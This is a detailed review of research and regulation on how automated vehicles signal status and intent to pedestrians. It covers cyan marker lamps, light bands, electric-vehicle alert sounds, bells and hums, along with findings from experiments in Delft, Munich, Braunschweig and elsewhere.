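People can mistake cyan for green, and De Winter and Dodou report that the risk depends on the exact tone. They conclude that researchers have not established whether cyan, yellow, orange or purple is best. When Guo and colleagues asked their participants what they would like to see, 48 mentioned green, 32 movement and 31 symbols. Guo and colleagues also cite a recommendation from earlier research to use green when the car is yielding, and to avoid both green and red when it is not. The brake lights in Munich did not follow this recommendation, because they were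 green on cars that kept going.

The danger of mistaking cyan for green depends on what the cyan lamp means. If it means "I am yielding", a pedestrian who sees green will probably cross, which is the right response. If it means only "a computer is driving", the lamp will also be lit on cars that are not going to stop, and a pedestrian who sees green may take it as permission to cross in front of one. Regulators are moving towards using cyan to mean only that a computer is driving.

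### What a status lamp tells a pedestrian

The idea of a status lamp has been around for some time. Bruce Breslow, a former director of Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles, called it the "Bresbulb", according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

The lamp could help a pedestrian interpret the behaviour of the person in the driver's seat. If that person is reading a newspaper, the pedestrian need not conclude that the car is out of control, and if they look up and smile, the pedestrian should not conclude that it will stop. But the lamp does not indicate whether the car has detected anyone or whether it will yield, which a person at the kerb needs to know.

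*Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017) tested whether pedestrians acted differently when they believed a car was self-driving. On a closed road in Delft, a fake driver sat behind the wheel while the passenger steered with a joystick. In some trials the fake driver read a newspaper, and in others signs on the car's roof, or on its bonnet and sides, presented it as self-driving. Participants also met the car as an ordinary vehicle. The main measure was the critical gap, roughly the smallest gap in front of the car in which a person would still cross.

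Most participants noticed the differences in the car's appearance, and most believed that it was driving itself at least some of the time. They also reported that its appearance had influenced them, but neither their critical gaps nor their reported stress differed significantly between the conditions. They may have been wrong about what influenced them, which would be a good reason to distrust questionnaires on this subject, or the study may have missed a small effect. Either way, a small turquoise lamp is unlikely to change how people cross if a large sign and a driver hidden behind a newspaper made so little difference.

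The lamp might still matter in situations the thesis did not cover, such as a low-speed standoff in which both sides are waiting for a gesture. It may also be more useful to police officers than to pedestrians, since an officer who sees someone asleep at the wheel would want to know whether the car is driving itself.

### Lamp rules in the US, the UN system and China

Nearly all the drafts now before regulators derive from SAE J3134, a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE International. It covers the use, performance, installation and switching of marker lamps on vehicles with automated driving systems. It was first issued in May 2019, and the current version is *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025). It has no legal force unless a government adopts it.

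In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed in October 2026 to let manufacturers fit cyan lamps. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), the change would amend Standard 108, the federal rule on vehicle lighting, and comments closed on 25 November. A vehicle could have four to eight lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. They would shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could be lit only while the automated system is driving and nobody on board is expected to watch the road.

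The lamps would be optional. NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the evidence insufficient to require them on all automated vehicles. A pedestrian could learn something from a lit lamp, but could not infer from its absence that a person was driving, because driverless cars without lamps would also be legal.

Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, adds that manufacturers could not run extra cyan lights along the body. Together with the ban on flashing, this seems to rule out using cyan to signal what a car intends to do. The draft rule would not allow the pulsing cyan band that researchers tried in Leeds. If the rule becomes final, carmakers will need another colour to signal that a car is yielding, and much of the research on cyan signals will describe designs that they cannot use in the United States. Green may not be available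 either, at least on the standard lamps, because NHTSA does not allow headlamps, tail lamps or side markers to be blue or green (SEMA News, *NHTSA to Correct Lighting Standard References to Blue and Green Colors*).

The United Nations, whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, has been working on the same kind of lamp. Its road-safety forum recommends that highly automated vehicles communicate their "status and intention" (quoted by Stanford CIS), but the lamp regulation now in preparation covers only status.

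In April 2025, Japan's representative presented the UN lighting group with a survey of drivers' opinions in Japan, the US, the UK and Germany (UNECE, *ADS vehicle marker lamps*, 2025), and the chair encouraged a task force to draft a stand-alone regulation. At the group's October session, the chair and the experts from France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association supported lamps visible from all sides, for the benefit of pedestrians as well as the police (UNECE, *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp*, 2025).

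A working draft existed by September 2026. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), from an international group of lighting experts, specifies blue-green lamps for the front, rear and sides, with separate brightness levels for day and night. The rules would apply only to vehicles that have the lamps, and a tentative clause would let authorities prohibit their use. A companion proposal, UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would make the side lamps optional. It would also prohibit flashing and require the marker lamp to be off on whichever side the turn indicator is working.

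The reasons given in the companion proposal are social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles. They do not include helping people cross the road. That is realistic about what the lamp can do, but it means that neither the American nor the UN draft addresses the problem that started most eHMI research.

Publicly, China has not gone as far. Potter reports that it is studying similar ways to identify vehicles with higher levels of automation, and Stanford CIS mentions at least one Chinese developer that already uses a similar signal.

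### What vehicles in service display

Mercedes-Benz has done the most to put the status lamp on public roads. Its Drive Pilot system is Level 3, meaning the car drives itself under certain conditions but a person must take over when prompted. Turquoise lights indicate that the system is engaged. Potter describes tests in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, while Tech Briefs' *The Light That Tells You a Car Is Driving Itself* describes the lamp as already deployed on the company's Level 3 cars. Both describe it purely as a status signal. A pedestrian who sees it learns that the person in the driver's seat may not be watching the road.

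Zoox's brochure, by contrast, describes a lighting system that shows other road users what the vehicle "will do next", and sound that identifies the vehicle to a waiting passenger. Signals of intent may be more useful on this vehicle than on most. It has no front or back and can drive either way, so a pedestrian beside a parked one can't tell from its shape which way it will set off. The brochure doesn't describe what the lights look like or mention any test of whether people understand them.

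In the talk *The Crucial Role of Lighting in Sensing, Perception, and Communication*, the company's lighting manager, Zhu (2023), favoured projecting messages onto the road for pedestrians and cyclists, but noted that projections need more brightness and contrast to be visible in daylight. The alternatives included LED displays and coloured light bars. In one example, a vehicle merging into a bike lane signals that it will yield to the people already there. Zhu also warned that some of this technology might require rule changes, and that the United States often makes such changes more slowly than the EU or China.

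## Whether signals add anything to the vehicle's motion

Zoox and Mercedes-Benz have put extra lights on their vehicles, but plenty of driverless cars do without them. According to Tran and colleagues, most publicly documented driverless services in China appear to have no dedicated eHMI. Sceptics think these services are missing very little. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Pedestrians decide when to cross from a vehicle's speed and distance.
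2. Drivers rarely signal to pedestrians explicitly today.
3. So a driverless car that brakes clearly leaves no gap for a signal to fill.

De Winter and Dodou present both this argument and the case against it. The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that a driverless car's braking is usually clear and that nobody would benefit from better signals than drivers give now.

### Speed and distance

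Michael Clamann and colleagues at Duke University put a display on the front of a van disguised to look driverless, and 50 people decided when to cross in front of it. One version of the display gave advice (walk or don't walk) and the other gave information about what the vehicle intended. Neither reliably changed how long people took to decide. Clamann (2017), in *Did It See Me?*, reports that 76% of participants said they had seen the display, but only 12% said they had used it to make their decision. When the researchers asked for the main piece of information behind the decision, 56% named the vehicle's distance, 46% its speed and 24% the density of traffic. Only 4% named the display. (Some people evidently gave more than one answer.)

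The questionnaire results are less clear-cut than the 12% figure alone would imply, because 46% also said that using a display made the decision easier. People are poor judges of what influences them. In the Delft experiment with the newspaper and the roof signs, participants said the car's appearance had affected them, although their crossing behaviour hardly changed. The decision times are better evidence, though an experiment with 50 people could easily miss a small effect.

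In real traffic, many pedestrians don't see the signal. De Winter and Dodou describe a test by Cefkin and colleagues (2019) in which pedestrians on busy city streets often failed to notice a light strip that signalled a car's intentions. In a Wizard-of-Oz study by Shutko and colleagues (2018), also in real traffic, pedestrians glanced at the car no more often when it had a signal than when it had none.

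These results count against the particular lights more than against the idea of signalling with lights. People may have ignored the lights because they didn't need them, or because the lights were unfamiliar and the street had many other things to look at. Most of the people Cefkin and colleagues interviewed liked the idea and expected to pay more attention once they were used to the lights, but people can easily say this in an interview without later doing it.

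For *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore, Currano and colleagues sent a car with a hidden driver and no added signals into everyday traffic and watched how pedestrians reacted. Some were surprised and others did not notice anything unusual, but all crossed in front of the car. Moore and colleagues conclude that the car's motion may be enough in routine interactions.

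Pedestrians clearly can cross without a signal, and they rely mainly on speed and distance. That doesn't show they would ignore a signal when speed and distance leave them in doubt. The study didn't include a car with a signal, which might have let people cross sooner or with less worry. In this study, a human was also working the brakes, so the pedestrians were responding to human driving, and those who noticed nothing unusual presumably assumed that somebody was at the wheel.

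### The driver's face

Drivers seldom gestured to pedestrians in the three cities where researchers counted gestures. But when Holländer, Colley and colleagues asked 32 people how they usually decide whether it is safe to cross, 16 said they wait for a sign from the driver, such as eye contact or a gesture (*Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians’ Crossing Behavior*, 2019). This was the most common answer, and 14 people mentioned distance. The observers in the three cities did not record eye contact, which may explain much of the mismatch.

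Sceptics reply that pedestrians often cannot see the driver's eyes because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windscreen. Two studies nevertheless found that pedestrians often look at drivers. In one, described by De Winter and Dodou, 36 people wearing eye-trackers walked through a parking garage and often glanced at drivers, though also at the wheels and backs of cars. In the other, Uttley and colleagues (2020) observed a car park where pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Drivers tended either to stop or to carry on when the pedestrian looked, and were more likely to slow down without stopping when the pedestrian did not.

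Uttley and colleagues think that a pedestrian's look prompts the driver to make a clear decision. They only observed the encounters, however, so pedestrians might instead look up more often at drivers who are already acting decisively. Car parks are also unusual, with low speeds and few rules about who goes first.

An online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022) used a more ordinary scene, with one car approaching one pedestrian. The researchers varied when the driver made eye contact and whether the car yielded, and participants held down a key for as long as they thought it was safe to cross. The car's movement mattered most. Participants did not want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if the driver was looking at them. Eye contact had no effect when the car was too far away for them to see where the driver was looking, and they could decide what to do without eye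 contact. But it made them considerably more willing to cross while the car was slowing down or waiting.

So the claim that drivers rarely signal is true of gestures but much less true of looks. A driverless car removes some of this communication, mostly in the last few seconds of an encounter. A virtual reality study by Epke and colleagues (2021) provides some evidence that a device can replace it. Participants gestured to a car that they wanted to cross, and they ended the gesture sooner when the car displayed "I SEE YOU" in reply.

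### When movement is hard to read

De Winter and Dodou also argue that movement itself causes accidents. They cite Habibovic and Davidsson's (2012) analysis of 56 crashes at European intersections, 20 involving pedestrians and 36 involving cyclists. In 36 of the 56 crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. For example, some thought the driver had seen them and would make allowances, and others got the timing wrong.

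This shows that people can see a vehicle without knowing what it will do, but it is weak evidence for a yielding light. The vehicles in these crashes presumably were not yielding, so the light would have been off, and the person would have had to infer from this that the vehicle would not yield. A sample of crashes also cannot show how often people misjudge vehicles without being hit. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that an automated vehicle that reliably detected the cyclist could simply slow down. Their other suggestion, that the vehicle signal its turns early, addresses the misjudgement more directly.

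A better reason to doubt that movement is enough is that the same movement can have several causes. A car slowing to join a queue may look exactly like one slowing for a pedestrian, a situation Lee and colleagues staged in Leeds. A car approaching a corner has to slow whether or not it will yield. Even perfect perception of speed would not help, because the pedestrian needs to know why the car is slowing.

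Drivers can have the same difficulty. *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (Morris, Craig and colleagues, 2024) reports observations of traffic around a driverless shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota, with a top speed of about 11 mph (18 km/h). The shuttle yielded to pedestrians more often than human drivers did. But drivers were more likely to overtake it while it was stopped for someone on a crossing, which is dangerous because the shuttle can hide the pedestrian. The shuttle flashed its hazard lights when it yielded, and in follow-up surveys people often thought this meant it was loading or unloading passengers.

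In a driving simulator with 46 participants, those who saw text and an icon on the back of the shuttle were almost twice as likely to stop and wait as those who saw flashing hazard lights, and almost 40% less likely to overtake it dangerously. The hazard lights were a misleading signal, so the gain over no signal may be smaller. Still, the shuttle had already stopped, so its movement could not have been any clearer.

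Some researchers have tried to make movement more expressive. Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed 1,104 people animated clips in which a car shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it was going to stop. According to de Winter and Dodou, shifting towards the pedestrian did make people expect the car to stop, but the effect was small and few understood the manoeuvre. Many thought the car was avoiding them or that something had gone wrong. A special movement therefore needs explaining, just as a light does, and its only apparent advantage is saving the cost of the light.

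Braking earlier is the more obvious remedy, and pedestrians in a virtual reality experiment by Fuest and colleagues (2020) preferred a car that began to brake 25 m away to one that began at 16 m. However, they took longer to recognise what the early-braking car was doing. Early braking is usually gentler, so the car's speed changes less each second.

### Announcing a plan before braking

Even if a vehicle's movement always made its plans clear eventually, a signal could show them sooner. De Winter and Dodou make this argument in their review, using the term "superhuman performance" for what traffic could gain if vehicles displayed their plans in advance. On this view, an eHMI is an addition to today's traffic, so it hardly matters how often drivers signal now. Their main evidence is the Munich experiment, where the earliest signals, which came on before braking, helped most.

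Holländer and colleagues make a similar point about turn indicators. If researchers asked people what they rely on, they would probably name the car's movement ahead of the blinking light. Yet indicators are useful because they let everyone else adapt before the car turns.

Their own experiment tested displays in two situations where a car's movement is hard to interpret. In one, the car came from behind a pedestrian who was about to turn and cross. In the other, it came round a corner, so it might have been slowing for the bend. The 32 participants walked in virtual reality, and the car had a blank display or one of three active ones: a smile, a robot in the driver's seat that waved, or a green walking figure that changed to a raised yellow hand when the car was not stopping. The researchers did not explain any of the displays to the participants.

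When the car was stopping, people stepped into the road sooner with every active display. The average reduction in time, measured from when they first saw the car, ranged from 0.94 seconds with the robot to 1.85 seconds with the walking figure. Afterwards, 78% said they had relied on both the car's speed and the display, whereas only 12% said they used the display on the Duke van. The harder situations may partly explain the difference, as may the virtual street, which had nothing else moving in it.

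The displays saved time because people did not wait as long to be sure the car was stopping. With the walking figure, 42% stepped into the road while the car was still moving, compared with 8% when the display was blank. The displays did not prevent any mistakes, because nobody stepped out in front of a car that was not stopping, even when its display was blank.

This is the benefit de Winter and Dodou have in mind, but it carries a risk because pedestrians can't check the signal against the vehicle's motion until the braking starts. Kaleefathullah and colleagues reasoned that people who relied mainly on movement would seldom be misled by a false signal, but many of their participants were.

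### Varying the braking and the light together

Researchers have to vary both the signal and the braking to separate their effects. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, did this with 43 people and a real van on a test track in Braunschweig. Dark film hid the driver, and participants wore ear muffs so they could not hear the electric motor slow down. They had to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding to them.

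The van approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 m away. It braked either gently from 27.5 m or harder from 20 m. A cyan light band below the windscreen was off, steadily lit or slowly pulsing. The steady light meant only that the van was driving itself, while the pulsing light also meant that it was yielding. The pulsing always began at 27.5 m, so it preceded the late braking by 0.9 seconds.

With the pulsing light, people set off an average of 1.52 seconds after braking began, compared with 2.50 seconds with no light and 2.66 seconds with the steady light. Lau and colleagues timed everything from the start of braking, and by that measure late braking produced quicker crossings. But late braking also started later, so it helps to measure all the times from the same point. The last two columns below are calculated from the van's speed and braking rate, and are approximate because they use average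 crossing times.

| Braking | Light | Set off after braking began | Set off after van passed 27.5 m | Van's speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, gentle | Off | 3.06 s | 3.1 s | 11 km/h |
| Late, harder | Off | 1.94 s | 2.8 s | 11 km/h |
| Early, gentle | Pulsing | 1.96 s | 2.0 s | 18 km/h |
| Late, harder | Pulsing | 1.08 s | 2.0 s | 19 km/h |

Without a light, people waited until the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, regardless of how it braked. With the pulsing light, they set off about two seconds after the pulsing began, again regardless of how the van braked. It looks very much as if people judged the van's speed when there was no light and responded to the signal when there was one. With the light, seven people even set off before the late-braking van had started to slow down.

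The braking still affected how people felt. With the pulsing light, they trusted the van more when it braked early (5.8 out of 7) than late (5.2). They found the van's behaviour slightly less reassuring with a steady light than with no light, perhaps because they had learned to expect pulsing. This suggests that the status lamps now before regulators may not reassure pedestrians, though people who had never seen the light pulse might not mind a steady one.

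Braking mattered more in an earlier experiment with a real car. According to Lau and colleagues' summary, Dey, Matviienko and colleagues compared gentle braking from 45 m away, hard braking from 45 m followed by a slow roll, and hard braking from 24 m. People felt safer with a light signalling that the car was yielding than with no light, but they were more willing to cross when the light accompanied early or gentle braking than when it accompanied late, hard braking. These participants rated their willingness to cross but did not walk, so they may have had more time to consider the braking than people in Braunschweig, who were asked to go as soon as they understood.

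*Pedestrians' perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs* (Horn, Madigan and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from light signals. A Jeep drove itself, with a safety driver on board, at a test track near Turin. Twenty-four employees of the carmaker's research centre stepped forward when it was 10, 15 or 20 m away and raised an arm when they felt safe to cross. One light band pulsed across the whole windscreen to show that the Jeep was yielding. Another lit only a small block, which followed the pedestrian to show that the Jeep had detected them. Neither affected when people felt safe, how soon they noticed the braking or how confident they were.

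The car's top speed of about 13 km/h probably explains much of this. At that speed it needed five and a half seconds to cover 20 m, which is long enough for a pedestrian to cross a narrow road even if the car never brakes. Most participants raised their arms at that distance, before the car began braking. Safety ratings were around 9 out of 10 in every condition, so a light could have raised them only slightly. In a study by Lee and colleagues (2020), which Horn and colleagues cite, flashing headlights made a difference only at speeds of roughly 40 to 56 km/h and with gaps of two to three seconds.

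Horn and colleagues also did not explain the lights to participants, whereas participants in Braunschweig had a demonstration and practice runs. When the researchers near Turin asked what the full band meant, 13 people said the car had detected them, five said it was braking, four said it was safe to cross and four did not know.

Whether participants were told what the signals meant may also explain some of the disagreement between other studies. Lau and colleagues cite a real-vehicle study by Loew and colleagues (2022) in which people crossed earlier with a pulsing light, and one by Faas and colleagues (2020) in which people felt safer with a light but did not start crossing reliably sooner. In a simulator study by BMW, the type of light signal did not affect when people started to cross, but they started earlier when told what the signals meant. A light that needs explaining is less useful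 on a real street, where most people will not have been told what it means.

### Longer exposure and public roads

Pedestrians might learn what a signal means through repeated exposure, without being told. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* reports on 21 people who attended three sessions in a controlled outdoor setting and held a button while they felt safe to cross. As they gained experience, they felt safer close to a yielding vehicle if it had an eHMI that displayed its status, what it had perceived and its intention to yield. This makes it less likely that the benefit in single-session experiments is just novelty. However, the study measured how safe people felt rather than how they walked, and volunteers who keep returning to an experiment pay more attention than commuters would.

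The longest exposure took place at an airport, where Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles for three and a half months. De Winter and Dodou report that the 197 staff who answered questions afterwards were moderately positive. They rated how often they had good experiences with the lights at 3.35 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and bad experiences at 1.99. When Forke and colleagues (2021) tested an automated shuttle in mixed traffic, 17 people called its external signals necessary, eight called them helpful but unnecessary, and five called them unnecessary. Sixteen said the signals made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, and 14 saw no difference.

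Robotaxis should be providing much better evidence by now. Tran and colleagues note that Waymo has tried a roof dome that displays messages, while the Chinese services rely mostly on movement and ordinary vehicle lights. The Chinese services show that a car can share streets with pedestrians without a special signal. But we can't learn much about whether a signal would make pedestrians hesitate less by comparing these services with Waymo, because the cities, cars and driving software all differ. An operator could find out by switching off the signal on a random half of its cars for a few months and comparing how long pedestrians wait.

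Pooling the existing experiments also cannot settle whether signals add anything to the vehicle's motion. Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis but decided against it because researchers use the same name for different measures and often don't report effect sizes.

### Where a signal helps most

The sceptics are right about a large share of encounters. A light on the front adds little when a car is far away or plainly going too fast to stop, and people may not notice it on a busy street. A signal is most useful when the car has slowed enough that it is no longer an obvious threat but might still drive on. Eye contact mattered in this situation in the experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, and the pulsing light in Braunschweig led people to go while the van was still doing 18 km/h.

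Ambiguous slowing is in principle the clearest case for a signal, because pedestrians can't tell from a car's motion whether it is slowing for a bend, a queue or a person. Direct evidence is limited. Holländer and colleagues tested displays in two awkward situations, with no easy one for comparison. The displays cut decision times by up to 35% when the car came from behind and by up to 25% when it was turning, so the saving was no larger for the turning car, whose reason for slowing was more doubtful. A signal resolves the doubt only if the car reserves it for yielding to pedestrians.

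Low speed also helps, because pedestrians have time to look and a small change in speed is hard to see. Horn and colleagues cite observations by Schneemann and Gohl (2016) that pedestrians looked for eye contact in a 30 km/h zone but relied on the vehicle's behaviour in a 50 km/h zone. The Jeep near Turin shows that low speed is not enough, though. If people can comfortably cross before the car arrives, they don't need to know what it will do. A signal is more likely to be useful when the car has almost stopped and the car and pedestrian are each waiting for the other.

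It is plausible that the car's intention matters more on unmarked roads, because without a crossing or a traffic light nobody is sure who should go first. The participants in Braunschweig did not have right of way. But those in the study by Loew and colleagues did, and they also set off earlier with a light, so having priority evidently does not persuade people that a particular car will yield.

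## Motor tones, bells and speech as signals of intent

A pedestrian can hear a sound from a car without looking at it, perhaps while watching a child or a second car coming from the other side. It is less obvious that they can tell from the sound what the car is about to do.

Researchers have tried both continuous and discrete sounds. A continuous sound plays whenever the vehicle is running and changes with its speed, like engine noise. A discrete sound marks an event, such as a bell that rings while the car is yielding or a voice that announces "safe to cross". In principle, people can understand a continuous sound without training, because a falling note suggests slowing down. However, they have to compare what they hear now with what they heard a second ago. With a bell, they only have to notice whether it is ringing, provided they know what the ringing means.

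### The sound that electric cars must make

A petrol engine's continuous sound acts as a signal without having been designed as one, but electric motors are nearly silent at low speed. *Sound Decisions* (Moore, Currano and Sirkin, 2020) cites government figures showing that electric vehicles are 10% more likely than combustion cars to have incidents with pedestrians and 51% more likely to have accidents with cyclists. Regulators responded by requiring an acoustic vehicle alerting system (AVAS), which makes an artificial running sound. The American rule, NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016), is intended to reduce crashes with pedestrians, especially blind and visually impaired people.

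The UN rule, UNECE's *Regulation No 138* (2017), requires a sound whenever a quiet vehicle is moving at up to 20 km/h. Above that speed, lawmakers assume the tyres and wind make enough noise. The American rule, NHTSA's *Standard No. 141; Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2018), also covers stationary cars that are ready to drive, and applies up to 30 km/h.

| Vehicle | UN minimum, dB(A) | US minimum, dB(A) |
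|---|---|---|
| Standing still | none | 44 |
| 10 km/h | 50 | 51 |
| 20 km/h | 56 | 57 |
| 30 km/h | none | 62 |
| Reversing | 47 | 48 |

dB(A) is the decibel adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches. The American figures apply to manufacturers who build the sound from two frequency bands. These figures include only those bands, so the columns are not strictly comparable. A sound of 56 dB(A) is roughly as loud as a quiet conversation. The UN rule also sets a maximum of 75 dB(A), measured 2 m away.

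The EU's own AVAS requirement, which also stops at 20 km/h, is in a 2014 regulation on vehicle noise. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal that regulation. Cars would still have to make the sound, because an annex from the Council of the European Union lists the UN rule as the AVAS requirement. The proposal was still in negotiation in June 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles*, an entry in a legislative tracker.

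### Why the sound reveals presence more than intent

Both rules require the sound to change with speed. Under the UN rule, at least one tone must rise in pitch by an average of 0.8% or more per km/h between 5 and 20 km/h. Over the whole range, that is a rise of at least 12%, or about two semitones, the step from "do" to "re". The American rule regulates volume, which must increase by at least 3 dB from standstill to 10 km/h, from 10 to 20 km/h, and from 20 to 30 km/h. According to Moore and colleagues, the American regulator also considered a pitch change of 1% per km/h, but the final rule does not require one.

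A pedestrian with good hearing on a quiet street could tell from the sound that a car is slowing down, but not why. The sound makes the implicit communication in the car's movement easier to notice, so any ambiguity in the movement will also be in the sound.

The sound may also come too late. The UN rule first requires it when a slowing car reaches 20 km/h. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared reaches that speed less than two seconds, and only about 5 m, before it stops. Under the American rule, the sound must start just under three seconds and 12 m before the stop. In the test-track experiment in Braunschweig, people who saw a pulsing light were already setting off when the van was doing 18 or 19 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs (2016), a database of vehicle rules, records a clarification that the sound may also play outside the required speeds, so a manufacturer could start it earlier.

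There is also no common code for these sounds. In the United States, cars of the same model, year and trim must sound alike, but different models can sound quite different. The UN rule allows manufacturers to offer drivers a choice of sounds. The US regulator dropped a similar proposal because it considered the lack of a uniform sound a safety concern (CBT News' *U.S. safety regulators scrap proposal allowing EV owners to choose sound alerts*). Someone who has learned how one car sounds when it is stopping may therefore have to learn a different sound for the next.

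The UN rule is also written for vehicles with a driver. For instance, it allows a button that pauses the sound only if a driver in a normal seating position can reach it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R138* lists draft changes that would adapt the rule to automated vehicles.

### A motor tone on a campus road

Moore and colleagues tested whether a more expressive motor sound would make an automated car's intentions clearer. They began online, where 50 people rated 14 chords and another 50 compared seven of them in pairs. The winner was F-C-F, an open fifth, neither major nor minor. Tastes varied widely in the first survey, with every chord receiving ratings ranging from 1 to 9, and the average ratings did not differ reliably.

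The researchers then taped a Bluetooth speaker under the bonnet of a Toyota Prius and drove it repeatedly over a crossing on a university campus, with the driver hidden inside a car-seat costume. The lowest note of the chord was 349 Hz at a standstill and about 820 Hz at 45 km/h. It rose by 3% of its resting frequency for each km/h, nearly four times the UN minimum rate. The researchers had first planned to use notes three octaves lower, but these were hard to distinguish from road noise.

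The researchers interviewed 43 pedestrians and compared their answers with 41 interviews from an earlier round of the study, which used no added sound. On five-point scales, people who met the car with the sound rated the encounter 0.39 points higher for comfort and safety, and 0.49 points higher for how clearly the car had shown that it would stop and wait. Both differences were statistically reliable.

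Any effect on behaviour was smaller. Everyone crossed in front of the car in both rounds. Of the pedestrians who reached the crossing before the car stopped, 32% hesitated when the car had the sound and 39% when it did not, compared with 27% in front of ordinary cars. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The car's intent seemed clearer with the sound, which is a little strange because so few people noticed it. One person mentioned it unprompted. When asked, 27% said that the car sounded different from a conventional one, and nobody gave the sound as a reason for crossing. Moore and colleagues suggest that it may have worked subconsciously, which is possible, since people rarely think about engine noise either. But the two sets of interviews took place at different times, and the researchers did not switch the sound on and off at random. They found no effects of weather,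 season or day of the week, but accept that something else may explain the improvement.

The car also gave way to everyone, so the study cannot show whether the sound would help people recognise a car that was going to keep driving.

### Sounds that keep people on the kerb

*Exterior sounds for electric and automated vehicles* (Bazilinskyy, Merino-Martínez and colleagues, 2023) reports an online listening experiment from Delft in which 226 people heard car sounds with no picture of the car. In every clip, the car kept driving, approaching from 60 m away at a steady 30 km/h and passing 3 m from the listener after 7.2 seconds. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

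The 15 sounds were four steady tones between 350 and 2,000 Hz, four that went on and off every half second, four blends of closely spaced tones, a double beep, a diesel engine, and tyres on asphalt. People heard each one with and without the background noise of a quiet street. The main measure, which the researchers called crossing deterrence, was the share of the approach during which people did not hold the key. It averaged 44%.

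Across 30 sound clips, louder sounds deterred people more, with a correlation of .72 between deterrence and one standard measure of perceived loudness. High tones also deterred people more than low ones. But the sounds that deterred people more also tended to annoy them more, with a correlation of .66.

Tyre noise was a useful exception because it was the least annoying sound but had above-average deterrence, although people rated it harder to notice than the artificial sounds. Diesel engine noise showed a similar pattern. People probably already know that these noises mean a moving vehicle, whereas a pure tone could come from almost anything.

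Tones that went on and off deterred people less than steady tones did. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that people learn nothing during the gaps, and that a short beep gives them little chance to judge speed. The double beeps came a second apart, and a car at 30 km/h travels more than 8 m in that time. A continuous sound therefore seems better for signalling that a car is coming and how fast. This drawback doesn't apply to a bell that means "I am stopping", because people do not need to judge speed from it.

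Deterrence scores differed little between sounds, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, or a quarter of a second of the approach. Participants also used their own equipment and set the volume while listening to a song whose peak amplitude was about a tenth that of the loudest test sounds, so nobody knows how loud the sounds were at the ear. The ranking of the sounds deserves more confidence than the size of any effect.

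### A light, a bell and a drone

*Multi-Modal eHMIs* (Dey, Senan and colleagues, 2024), the most direct comparison of light and sound, tested a light band, a bell and a low hum called a drone, alone and in every combination. Including a car with no signal, this made eight versions.

Twenty-nine university students and staff stood in front of a 55-inch screen and watched videos of a Prius, its driver hidden, approaching at 50 km/h along an empty road with no pedestrian crossing. As the car came nearer, they used a slider to rate their willingness to cross. In some videos the car began to brake gently 45 m away and stopped 5 m short of the participant. In others it kept going at 50 km/h, or slowed to 20 km/h and drove past. Each participant watched 48 videos, seeing every combination of signal and behaviour twice.

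The table shows how each signal worked, and how many of the 29 participants volunteered praise or complaints when interviewers asked about their impressions.

| Signal | Car not yielding | Car yielding | Liked it | Disliked it or had difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light band | Steady cyan | Pulses 0.75 times a second | 6 | 7 |
| Bell | Silent | Rings 0.75 times a second | 12 | 5 |
| Drone | Steady, higher hum | Falling hum, then a steady low one | 9 | 13 |

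The drone consisted of three notes, at 43, 65 and 87 Hz when the car was at rest. This is the same open fifth as on the campus road, but three octaves lower. Each note was higher by 3% of its resting value for every km/h. At 50 km/h, the lowest note was therefore at

43 × (1 + 0.03 × 50) = 43 × 2.5 ≈ 107 Hz.

The percentages add rather than compound. Compounding would give almost 190 Hz and would not fit the figures from the campus car, whose rule the drone copied. As the car braked to a stop, its lowest note fell from about 107 Hz to 43 Hz, well over an octave.

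These notes are very low, in the range that Moore and colleagues abandoned because of road noise. Television speakers reproduce such notes poorly, so participants may have heard mostly overtones.

When the car was yielding, people were more willing to cross with any of the seven versions that had a signal than with none. The difference was reliable from about six seconds before the car stopped, roughly when it began to brake. No version with a signal did reliably better than another, and adding a sound to the light did not help people understand sooner. In Munich, a lamp, a light bar, a face and a word also worked about equally well on average.

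Dey and colleagues conclude that signals tend to work once people have learned them, so designers are free to consider preferences and accessibility. The first claim is convincing, but their method made it hard for any signal to do better than the others. Before each set of videos, an experimenter showed participants the signal, explained it and told them they could always trust it, so a signal that people can understand unaided had no advantage. The room was silent, so street noise could not mask the bell or the drone. Participants were already watching the car, so the study could not show whether a sound catches the attention of someone looking away. With only one car on the road, they also never had to work out where a sound was coming from, which several of them said would be difficult in traffic.

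The sample was also small, and the test corrected for multiple comparisons across 28 possible pairs of versions, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between two signals.

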